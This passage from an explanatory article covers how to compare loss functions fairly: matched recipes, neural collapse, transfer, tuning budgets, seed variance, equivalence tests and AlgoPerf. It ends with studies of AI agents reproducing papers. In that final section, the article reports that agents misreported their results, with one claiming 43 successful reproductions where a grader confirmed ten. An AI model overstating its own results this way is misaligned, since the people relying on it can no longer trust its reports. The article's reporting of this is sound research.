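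Averaging 16 runs reduces the first figure to 1.3 points, but it does not remove the uncertainty from having only 30 problems or the variation between training seeds. Measuring the variation between seeds requires repeating the training.

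## Where losses still differ after matching

Most of the matched comparisons so far were nearly tied. None of the domain-generalisation losses beat plain training by a full point, and nearly all the special multi-task optimisers were level with the plain sum. The table lists five of the gaps that remained after matching. Each pair of numbers gives the result for the older or simpler loss first, then the result for the competing loss. Lower is better for test error and FID.

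| Losses compared | Score | A gap that survived | The same pair elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, CosFace | Recall@1 | Cars196: 81.8, 85.5 | CUB200: 68.1, 67.3 |
| Labelled images only, VAT with entropy minimisation | Test error (%) | SVHN: 12.83, 5.35 | CIFAR-10: 20.26, 13.13 |
| Non-saturating GAN loss, WGAN GP | FID | CelebA: 55.0, 30.0 | MNIST: 6.8, 20.3 |
| Binary loss, full cross-entropy (SASRec) | NDCG@10 | MovieLens-1M: 0.131, 0.169 | Yelp, in another paper: 0.0146, 0.0127 |
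| DPO, SimPO | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Base: 24.8, 34.7 | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct: 36.3, 33.8 |

Only the semi-supervised loss leads in both columns. The other four rankings reverse when the dataset or the starting model changes. Seed noise is too small to explain the largest reversal, which is WGAN GP's.

### Losses that use more information

A loss computed only from 4,000 labelled images is limited to the information in those images. The semi-supervised losses also use unlabelled images, about 41,000 for CIFAR-10 and 65,000 for SVHN. Oliver and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. A network trained on a few labelled points draws a boundary that cuts through the crescents. The unlabelled points show where the crescents lie, so a good semi-supervised loss can move the boundary into the gap between them.

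The size of the gain fits this explanation. SVHN has 65 unlabelled images for each labelled one, and the best loss reduces the error by 58%. CIFAR-10 has ten, and the error falls by 35%. The datasets also differ in difficulty, so these two results do not establish a trend.

*Keeping Score* (2026) tests a new loss for neural ratio estimation, which trains a classifier on simulated data to find out which settings of a simulator best explain an observation. The standard loss is binary cross-entropy. Some simulators can also supply the slope of the data's log-probability with respect to each setting, and the new loss trains the network to match these slopes too. On the larger datasets, this improved the network as much as three times more training data would, in less total training time, although each batch took 17% to 33% longer.

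The paper compares the new loss with the right baseline, because a user who cannot get the slopes could spend the same time running more simulations. It also reports that a badly chosen weight on the slope term can make the network worse than one trained with binary cross-entropy. The new loss sets this weight automatically, but the evidence so far comes from the team that designed it.

### Losses that suit a dataset's classes

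The training half of SOP has 11,318 products with about five photographs each, while the training half of Cars196 has 98 car models with about 82 each. SOP's large number of classes probably helped the classification losses take the top five places on that dataset in the study by Musgrave and colleagues.

The number of classes can also affect a comparison indirectly, through the batch size. Patel and colleagues compared their recall loss with Smooth-AP, a 2020 loss that approximates average precision, starting from each of 15 pretrained vision transformers. The recall loss scored higher in all 15 comparisons on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, by 1.4 to 8.3 points of Recall@1, and in all 15 on SOP, by 1.4 to 4.1 points. On Cars196 it scored higher in seven, lower in seven and the same in one.

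On the first two datasets, the recall loss used batches of 4,000 images and Smooth-AP used batches of 384. On Cars196, four images from each of 98 classes make a batch of only 392, so the batch sizes were almost equal, and the recall loss's lead disappeared. But several of the networks score above 95% on Cars196, which leaves little room for a difference, and with a ResNet-50 the recall loss still led by 2.5 points.

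Another of their experiments used batches of 4,096 for both losses, on photographs of landmarks. The recall loss reached a mean average precision of 53.1, and Smooth-AP reached 52.7. Much of the recall loss's lead on iNaturalist and SOP may therefore come from its larger batches, although someone who can use batches that large still benefits. Running Smooth-AP with batches of 4,000 images on those two datasets would show how much of the lead comes from batch size.

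### Why many losses end up in the same place

Theory also gives a reason to expect classification losses to perform about equally well. Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) proved in *Are All Losses Created Equal* that cross-entropy, label smoothing and the focal loss have the same kind of optimal solution in a simplified model of a network.

The model keeps only the last layer, which multiplies a feature vector h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b to produce the raw outputs z. It assumes that the earlier layers are flexible enough to give every training image any feature vector. Training then chooses the vectors directly, by minimising

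(1/N) × Σ L(Wh + b, y) + weight decay on W, on all the vectors h, and on b

The proof starts from a property that the three losses share. For a true class y, each is bounded from below by a function φ of a single number:

L(z, y) ≥ φ(t), where t = Σ [z(k) − z(y)] over the wrong classes k

The two sides are equal only when all the wrong classes have the same output. For cross-entropy with K classes,

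φ(t) = ln(1 + (K − 1) × exp(t / (K − 1)))

If three classes have outputs 2, 1 and 0, and the first is the true class, then t is (1 − 2) + (0 − 2) = −3 and the loss is 0.41. Outputs of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same t but a loss of 0.37, which is the bound. Training can therefore lower the loss without changing t by making the wrong classes' outputs equal whenever they differ. Weight decay then determines how negative t should be, because a more negative t requires larger weights or features.

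Together these steps imply a solution known as neural collapse, in which all training images of a class get the same feature vector, and the class vectors are equally long and as far apart as possible. With K classes, the cosine between any two class vectors is −1/(K − 1), so the angle between them is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. The losses can produce vectors of different lengths, and so make the network more or less confident, but they all produce the same arrangement. Earlier papers had proved similar results for squared error.

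Zhou and colleagues also proved that the simplified problem has no bad local minima for cross-entropy and label smoothing, so gradient descent should find this solution. For the focal loss, the proof covers only the region where the predicted probability of the true class is at least 0.21.

The theorem requires equally large classes and more feature dimensions than classes. CIFAR-10 meets both conditions, but imbalanced data violate the first. The metric-learning networks trained on SOP violate the second because they have 128 outputs for thousands of classes, so the theorem gives no reason to expect ties there. It also covers only training images. The features of test images do not collapse in the same way, so experiments are needed to determine whether two losses tie on new images.

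Zhou and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of four widths with each of the four losses, for different numbers of epochs. They averaged results over three seeds and chose checkpoints using a tenth of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the widest network trained for 800 epochs fitted the training data perfectly, and its test accuracy was almost the same for every loss. With narrower networks or fewer epochs, some differences between losses were too large to ignore.

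A loss can therefore have a real lead at 100 epochs that vanishes at 800. That lead still matters to someone with limited compute, as does a lead that comes from a better choice of stopping point, but neither shows that the loss defines a better solution.

### Similar scores from different features

Two networks with equal scores may still rely on different parts of an image. Kobs, Steininger and colleagues tested this in *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2021), using the networks that Musgrave and colleagues had trained with 14 losses.

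Their first test used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output. For each image, they measured how much each pixel affects the distance between the image's embedding and that of an all-black image. They then correlated the maps of two networks for the same image.

| Networks compared | CUB200 | Cars196 | SOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two embedding losses | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.57 to 0.66 |
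| Two classification losses | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.43 to 0.55 |

On birds and cars, the family of the loss made almost no difference to which pixels the networks relied on. A network with ImageNet weights and no metric learning already had a correlation of 0.87 with the trained networks on birds, so the shared starting point explains much of the similarity. On SOP, where the two families also had different scores, the networks relied on different pixels. In a photograph of a chair, the network trained with the contrastive loss emphasised the legs and back, while the one trained with CosFace emphasised the seat.

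For the second test, Kobs and colleagues rendered 100,000 images of six car models, varying rotation, colour, background, camera height and sunlight independently. For each property, they counted how many of an image's nearest neighbours had the same value as the image, and calculated how many standard deviations this count was above chance. The properties ranked in the same order for all 14 losses, with car model first and rotation second.

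The embedding losses and the classification losses differed significantly in nine of the eleven properties. Rotation and camera height had more influence on the embedding with the embedding losses, while colours and the height of the sun had more influence with the classification losses.

The differences are statistically significant mainly because there are so many images. The average rotation scores are 39.1 for embedding losses and 37.8 for classification losses. These scores mean that about 24.1% and 23.7% of neighbours have the same rotation, against 12.5% by chance. A difference of 0.4 percentage points would hardly matter to a user. The evidence that models learn different features under different losses is much stronger on SOP than on cars.

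### Higher ImageNet accuracy, worse transfer

A loss can also do best in a matched comparison on its benchmark but make the network worse for other uses. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine losses and regularisers. For each, they tuned the settings on about 50,000 held-out training images, with three runs per setting, then trained eight networks with the best settings.

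All the alternatives except squared error beat ordinary softmax cross-entropy significantly, by up to 0.9 points. Kornblith and colleagues then tested the networks on eight other image datasets, both by freezing the network and training only a linear classifier on its features and by fine-tuning the whole network.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Average of eight, fine-tuned |
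|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.35 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.42 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.43 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.60 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.64 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.85 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

Compared with softmax cross-entropy, cosine softmax gains 0.9 points on ImageNet but loses 23.6 points on car classification with frozen features. Fine-tuning removes most of that drop, but also the benefit. The best average after fine-tuning is 0.2 points above softmax cross-entropy, which is not a significant difference.

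Class separation explains the pattern. It is one minus the ratio of the average distance between images of the same class to the average distance between any two images. At a separation of 0.35, images of the same class are 65% as far apart as images in general, and at 0.85 they are only 15% as far apart. A loss that packs each ImageNet class tightly discards differences within the class that a later task may need. Across the losses, separation and frozen-feature accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93.

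The pets dataset is an exception that supports this explanation. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 are ImageNet classes, so discarding differences within a breed does little harm. Similarly, when Kornblith and colleagues relearned the ImageNet classifier from 40,000 images, the networks with higher separation did better.

They also found that the losses change only about the last third of the network, which fine-tuning alters anyway. Combining several losses did not improve accuracy further, which suggests that they all improve it in the same way. These networks were still far from the full collapse that the theorem describes, so their differences do not contradict it.

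Ordinary tuning of the temperature in cosine softmax can miss a drop in transfer accuracy. Between temperatures of 0.04 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.5% or 77.6%, while frozen-feature accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. Tuning on ImageNet accuracy alone would therefore give a more or less random temperature in this range.

Later work supports the link between tight classes and poor transfer. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of one VGG17 network. Layers with stronger collapse, and so tighter classes, transferred worse (correlation −0.60) but were better at detecting images from unfamiliar classes (0.77). Cross-entropy also beat squared error at both transfer and detection.

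*A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that a moderate spread within classes transfers best. Average precision on object detection was 53.2 when the coefficient combining two parts of a contrastive loss was 0, 53.3 when it was 0.2, and 50.7 when it was 1. The drop at 1 is clear, but the 0.1-point gain at 0.2 is too small to mean much.

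Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, tried to keep the benefit of label smoothing without the tight packing. With α for the amount of smoothing, label smoothing adds this term to cross-entropy:

α × (output of the true class − average output)

The label smoothing term limits overconfidence when the network is right, but pushes the true class down further when the network is wrong. *MaxSup* penalises the class with the highest output instead. If the outputs are 1, 2 and 0 and the first class is the true one, the label smoothing term lowers the first output, while *MaxSup* lowers the second.

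On ImageNet with a small vision transformer, plain cross-entropy scored 74.21, label smoothing 75.91 and *MaxSup* 76.12. Label smoothing gained 1.7 points over cross-entropy, and *MaxSup* gained another 0.2. The comparison left out mixup and CutMix, two augmentations that also regularise, so both gains might be smaller with them. The *MaxSup* paper also reports better transfer than label smoothing, but the team that proposed the loss ran the tests.

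### When the shared recipe favours the older loss

Matching has a serious weakness. The shared recipe is often one that researchers developed over years with the older loss. A new loss that needs different settings then looks worse than it is, as FastAP did until it was trained with larger batches.

A fair comparison can require a small change to the recipe for one loss, as it does for sigmoid cross-entropy, which asks a separate yes-or-no question for each class. In a new network with all biases at zero, each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes starts with a probability of about 0.5, and the loss is about 693. Kornblith and colleagues instead started the biases at −ln 1000, so that each class starts at about 0.001 and the loss at about 8. Softmax cross-entropy does not have this problem because its probabilities always add up to one. An identical recipe would have put sigmoid cross-entropy, which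 tied for first place, at a disadvantage. Kornblith and colleagues also had to rescale cosine softmax at low temperatures, where training was unstable.

A neutral recipe doesn't solve the problem. Lucic and colleagues chose a network that none of their GAN losses was designed for, but it may still suit some of them better than others. They acknowledge that some losses could outperform the others under conditions they did not explore.

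A win for a new loss is more convincing if it comes in a recipe tuned for the older loss, as with the ImageNet gains of Kornblith and colleagues. If the new loss ties or trails there, it does not help as a simple replacement, but it could still be better in a recipe of its own.

One solution is to tune the whole recipe separately for each loss, but few researchers have the computing power to do so. Oliver and colleagues came close, with 1,000 trials per method that covered both shared and method-specific settings. The GAN comparison took about 6.85 years of computing on one GPU, even though it kept the network fixed.

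The number of random trials needed grows quickly with the number of settings being tuned. Suppose, as an invented example, that a loss has one setting of its own and a third of its range works well. Eight random trials have about a 95% chance of finding a good value. Now add four recipe settings, such as learning rate, batch size, weight decay and crop size, and suppose that a third of each range works well too. On average, only one trial in 243 gets all five right, so a 95% chance of success takes about 727 trials. With 50 trials, the chance is 19%.

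Using a separate recipe for each loss therefore removes a bias against the new loss, but with a small budget the result depends heavily on luck. It also makes a win harder to interpret, because the recipe found for the new loss might help the old one just as much. The comparison of the recall loss with Smooth-AP has this problem because it used unequal batches.

A check that needs less compute is to vary one part of the recipe that should matter in theory and repeat the search for every loss. Musgrave and colleagues did this in the test that improved FastAP's result. They varied only the batch size, on one dataset, and the search alone took another 2,800 training runs.

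Tests by people who did not invent the loss are rarer, but two from 2025 partly favour the newer choice. Lepage and colleagues found that cross-entropy improved SASRec, and Pan and colleagues found that SimPO beat DPO on the base models but not on the instruct models.

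## A controlled comparison from start to finish

The procedure below tests whether one loss is better than another. In the running example, which is invented, a team trains on photographs of birds and measures Recall@1. The new loss has two settings of its own, a margin and a scale, and the old loss has only a margin.

### Nine steps

1. State the claim before any training. "Better in this recipe" and "better when each loss is fully tuned" need different experiments, and one can be true while the other is false. The team also names the datasets, the score and the smallest gain that would matter to a user, here 1 point. Otherwise it could choose them after seeing the results, and the choice of datasets alone can produce a winner. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets. With 10 datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first in about 25%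 of subsets. With 20 datasets, this happened in about 15%.

2. Freeze the recipe. Apart from the settings that the search will vary, both losses get the same network, starting weights, cropping, optimiser and training length, in the same code. Anything that changes along with the loss could cause the gain. The team should also reproduce a published result for each loss, to catch mistakes in its own code. Goschenhofer, Hvingelby and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Semi-supervised Learning for Time Series Classification*, did this when they moved semi-supervised losses from images to data such as sensor readings. They wrote all the deep-learning methods in one codebase and checked it against published image-classification scores.

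3. Define the search spaces. Each search covers the loss's own settings and the shared settings that might suit one loss better than the other, above all the learning rate and weight decay. Fixing these at their usual values would tend to favour the old loss. A short pilot shows whether the best values lie at the edge of a range. If they do, the team widens the range before the real search.

4. Give both losses the same budget. Here each gets 50 trials, the upper end of the range that Omi and colleagues recommend. If one loss takes longer per run, the team can equalise computing time instead. Goschenhofer and colleagues allowed 100 GPU-hours for each deep-learning method on each dataset, including the supervised baseline. Experiments done while inventing the new loss were also tuning, so the team should report them and give the old loss extra trials to match.

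5. Select on validation data. One rule, fixed in advance, picks the settings and the checkpoint for both losses. Here it is the highest Recall@1 on species that are in neither the training set nor the test set. The lowest validation loss would not work, because the two formulas give numbers on different scales. (If the test data come from a new source, the choice of rule needs more care.)

6. Retrain the winners with new seeds. The best of 50 validation scores is partly luck, which a fresh run does not inherit. Ten seeds per loss take 20 runs. Each seed should give both losses the same starting weights, data order and data split. This pairs the runs, so an easy split raises both scores and cancels out in the difference.

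7. Repeat the search itself where possible. Ten runs with the same settings do not show what settings another search would have found. Each repetition draws new trials and new validation species, and retrains its own winners. One search per loss takes 100 runs in total and five take 500, so many teams will have to stop at one.

8. Use the test set once. When every choice is final, the team scores all the retrained models together. Looking earlier would let the test scores influence the choices. If the team later finds a bug, it reruns both losses and reports the results from before and after the fix.

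9. Report everything tried. This includes the search ranges, the pilot, the runs that crashed and the validation score of every trial, from which readers can draw tuning curves. Omitting crashed runs would make an unstable loss look better than it is.

### What averaging over seeds misses

Many papers average results over a few seeds, which often change only the starting weights. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much of the variation between runs comes from those weights. They used five tasks: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks and a prediction problem from immunology. On every task, they varied each source of randomness 200 times while holding the others fixed.

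The largest source of variance was the choice of examples for training and testing. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. In 20 independent hyperparameter searches of up to 200 trials with each of three search methods, randomness in the search added, on average, as much variance as the starting weights did. Smaller searches would probably vary more.

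Averaging removes only the errors that the runs do not share. If k runs use the same hyperparameters, and any two of their scores have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average = σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρσ²

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. Suppose σ is 1 point and ρ is 0.2. The average of ten runs then has a standard deviation of 0.53 points, compared with 0.32 for independent runs. For 100 runs the figures are 0.46 and 0.10. However many runs the team adds, the first figure never falls below 0.45.

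In the experiments, averaging 100 runs that differed only in their starting weights was at best as precise as averaging two runs that each had their own search. Varying everything except the search did much better. Averaging 100 of these runs was as precise as averaging between 2 and 100 runs that each had their own search, depending on the task. The 100 runs without separate searches took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 runs with a search each. A team that can run only one search per loss should therefore vary everything else, especially the data split.

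### Reading ten paired runs

Suppose the team has done one search per loss and ten paired runs. The new loss leads by 0.4 points on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the mean difference is 0.6/√10, or 0.19 points. With ten pairs, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on either side of the mean, from −0.03 to 0.83. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

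This does not show that the losses are equally good, because a very noisy experiment would also find no significant difference. In an equivalence test, as *Equivalence Tests* explains, the null hypothesis is instead that a difference worth caring about exists. The standard method is to try to reject it in both directions with two one-sided tests.

With the margin of 1 point that the team chose at the start, the two tests are:

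- Is the true difference −1 or lower? The observed mean is (0.4 + 1)/0.19 = 7.4 standard errors above −1.
- Is the true difference +1 or higher? The observed mean is (1 − 0.4)/0.19 = 3.2 standard errors below +1.

With ten pairs, 1.83 standard errors are enough to reject at the 5% level, so the team rejects both. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* gives the shortcut of checking that the whole 90% interval lies within the margin. Here the interval runs from 0.05 to 0.75. It is a 90% interval rather than a 95% one because each test has its own 5% error rate.

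The two results are compatible. The new loss may be slightly better, but the data do not quite exclude a tie. They do exclude a gain of a full point, so the experiment supports the conclusion that there is no meaningful difference for anyone who would switch losses only for a point or more. It does not support that conclusion for someone who cares about half a point, because the 90% interval extends beyond 0.5.

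The table shows how the result would change under other designs if the average lead were still 0.4 points. In the unpaired row, each loss's scores have a standard deviation of 0.8. In the last row, each of five searches gives one average difference, and these differences also have a standard deviation of 0.8.

| Design | 95% interval | 90% interval | Better than zero? | Within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
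| Ten paired seeds | −0.03 to 0.83 | 0.05 to 0.75 | Not shown | Yes |
| Ten unpaired seeds per loss | −0.35 to 1.15 | −0.22 to 1.02 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Twelve paired seeds | 0.02 to 0.78 | 0.09 to 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Five repeated searches | −0.59 to 1.39 | −0.36 to 1.16 | Not shown | Not shown |

With twelve seeds, the new loss is significantly better and also equivalent within the margin. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* notes that the two kinds of test can both reject their null hypotheses, since those hypotheses are different. The last row is the most realistic estimate of what another team would find after its own search, and it supports neither conclusion.

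Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because any two losses count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough. Johny and Sankoorikal used a margin of 3 ROC-AUC points in their seizure-detection study. They describe it as an analysis threshold with no clinical validation and report that smaller margins support fewer equivalences. The +0.01-point gain from adapting CBraMod had a narrow 95% interval, from −0.02 to +0.04, but all five seeds used the same two test patients, so the interval does not cover the variation between patients. For the rotated patient groups, they averaged the seeds within each group, based the interval on the five group averages, and corrected for the overlap between the groups' training data.

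Bouthillier and colleagues recommend measuring the share of paired runs that the new method wins. They call the method better if the bootstrap interval for this share lies above 50% and reaches past 75%. In the example, if the differences are normally distributed, the new loss wins about 75% of the time. But with eight wins in ten pairs, the interval runs from 50% to 100%, so the result is inconclusive. They calculate that 29 pairs are needed to detect a 75% win rate reliably. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of real improvements, while comparing single runs missed about 75%.

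### AlgoPerf and what a loss benchmark could borrow

A team that designs its own comparison can still unintentionally choose search ranges or stopping rules that suit its own loss. A public benchmark can fix such rules for everyone. AlgoPerf, run by an MLCommons working group, does this for training algorithms, such as optimisers and their learning-rate schedules. It measures how long each takes to reach a set validation score on fixed hardware. The organisers fix the dataset, network and loss of each task, and an entry can change only a few things, such as the update rule, the schedule and the way batches are drawn. The batch size is the only setting that may differ between tasks.

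*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) describes the rules and the first competition, which had 18 entries. Under the "external tuning" rules, an entrant submits one search space for all tasks. The organisers draw five settings from it and keep the fastest run that reaches the target. They repeat this five times with new seeds and take the median. The "self-tuning" rules allow no outside search, so an entry must either use one configuration for every task or tune itself during training, with the tuning counted in its training time.

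On one image task, three entries, including the baseline, reached the target in at least one of the five repetitions but in fewer than the three required for a score. With a single repetition, whether they counted as successes would have depended on luck.

The organisers also test each entry on altered versions of some tasks, for example with a different activation function. An entry that trains too slowly on the altered version loses its score on the original. Even the baseline lost its score this way on a task of predicting molecular properties. Distributed Shampoo, the winner under external tuning, was about 28% faster than the baseline on average.

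*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover 13 entries under the self-tuning rules on nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no learning-rate schedule, came first, scoring 0.57 out of 1. It scored 0.44 in another software framework, which shows why both sides of a comparison should use the same code.

Second place went to an entry named after AdEMAMix, a newer optimiser that adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. The entry was set to phase in this average over 500,000 steps, but the runs lasted only 8,000 to 113,000, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. It scored 0.52, while a version that used the slow average scored 0.25 and came twelfth. For a new loss, retraining without its extra term would show whether the term has any effect.

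The study also ran the same 100 settings of each of four optimisers on all nine tasks. The scores in the table are the time budget divided by the time to reach the target, averaged over tasks, so higher is better. For runs that did not reach the target, the study extrapolated the time.

| Optimiser | One setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task | Settings that scored 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
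| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 70% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 71% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 1% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 85% |

NAdamW is slightly ahead when all tasks share one setting, and Muon is clearly ahead when each task has its own. The claim therefore has to be specified first, because "Muon is faster than NAdamW" is false in the first case and true in the second. The last column is harder to interpret because DiLoCo's learning-rate range spanned a factor of about 3, while NAdamW's spanned a factor of 500. That may be much of the reason DiLoCo looks so easy to tune.

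A loss benchmark could fix the optimiser and have each entrant submit a loss, along with one search space for all datasets that covers the learning rate and weight decay. Someone who wants the old losses to win should write the search spaces for those losses. The organisers would draw the trials, repeat the search, select on validation data and score the winners on a test set that entrants never see. The altered tasks could use a different backbone or batch size, which would expose a loss that works only in its inventors' training setup.

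Two parts of AlgoPerf transfer less well to comparing losses. It measures time to a target, which is the wrong measure because researchers usually propose a loss to get a better final score. Its five trials also mostly test how well an entrant has narrowed the search space beforehand, possibly with thousands of private runs. Altered tasks discourage this but cannot prevent it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, which proposed AlgoPerf, warns that a valid entry may need more thought about tuning than inventors of optimisers are used to. The benchmark also takes a lot of computing; in the first competition, scoring one entry under external tuning took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

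### When a full search is unaffordable

The bird example takes 120 runs with one search per loss, or 520 with five searches per loss and two final seeds per search. A team with a tenth of that budget has several options.

The simplest option is to make a narrower claim. A team that runs both losses at their default settings can still report that the new loss is better as a drop-in replacement in one recipe, but nothing broader.

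If only a few trials are possible, the old loss should get most of them, so that extra tuning cannot explain a win for the new one. With a fixed compute budget, running more trials is usually more useful than running more seeds. Omi and colleagues point out that extra seeds cannot make up for a poorly explored search space.

A team can also shorten each trial. Goschenhofer and colleagues used Hyperband, a search method that starts many settings and stops the weak ones early, which can put a loss that improves late at a disadvantage. They also tuned each method with 500 labelled examples and reused the settings for 50 to 1,000 labels. This required one search per method and dataset instead of five, but assumed that the best settings do not depend on the number of labels. Tuning on a smaller network is riskier, because the best DPO settings changed so much with model size.

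Finally, a team can reuse someone else's search. Omi and colleagues released all their trained policies with the scores and hyperparameters, so a team with a new algorithm can compare it with baselines that have already had up to 200 trials. This works only if the new algorithm trains on the same data and is evaluated in exactly the same way.

### AI agents that re-run papers

Much of the work in checking a paper is installing old software, finding data and fixing code. AI agents can now do some of this. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do it on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper, it set one result to reproduce, a tolerance and a limit on GPU time. Four agents, each built on a different language model, tried every paper once. Another model graded each run from its logs and outputs, and it agreed fairly well with human graders (an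 F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| What the paper's authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. The average cost was $12.21 per run, or $66 per confirmed reproduction. More GPU time would not have helped much, because failed attempts used only 29% of their allowance on average. The most common error, made in 63 attempts, was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Of the 73 successes, 58 ran the authors' code.

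The agents' own reports were unreliable: one agent reported 43 successes when the grader confirmed ten, and another reported 19 when the grader confirmed 27. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest agents would probably do better than those tested. A failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 attempts, the agent ran the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance, and nobody had reproduced the papers by hand to show whether the agent, the seed or the paper was responsible.

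A larger and looser effort took place in July and August 2026. According to a summary of Abid's post *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from that year's ICML conference. The automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 as fully reproduced. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so one agent's verdict on a paper is not enough. The organisers offered the first 750 participants $20 each in GPU credit, according to their page *Reproducing ICML 2026* (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, 2026). That pays for a few small experiments but seldom for a hyperparameter search.

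Reproducing a number is also a weaker check than a controlled comparison. If the network and the tuning changed along with the loss, an agent that re-ran both rows of the table would reproduce the whole gain without learning how much of it came from the loss. To find out, it would have to test the old loss with the newer network and the same tuning, which takes many more training runs.

Agents make the labour cheaper, but not those training runs. GPU time was 78% of the cost in RECLAIM, even though each agent had to reproduce only one result per paper. Johny and Sankoorikal's controlled check of a single paper cost about $4,856 at cloud prices, roughly as much as all the RECLAIM runs on 100 papers ($4,835).
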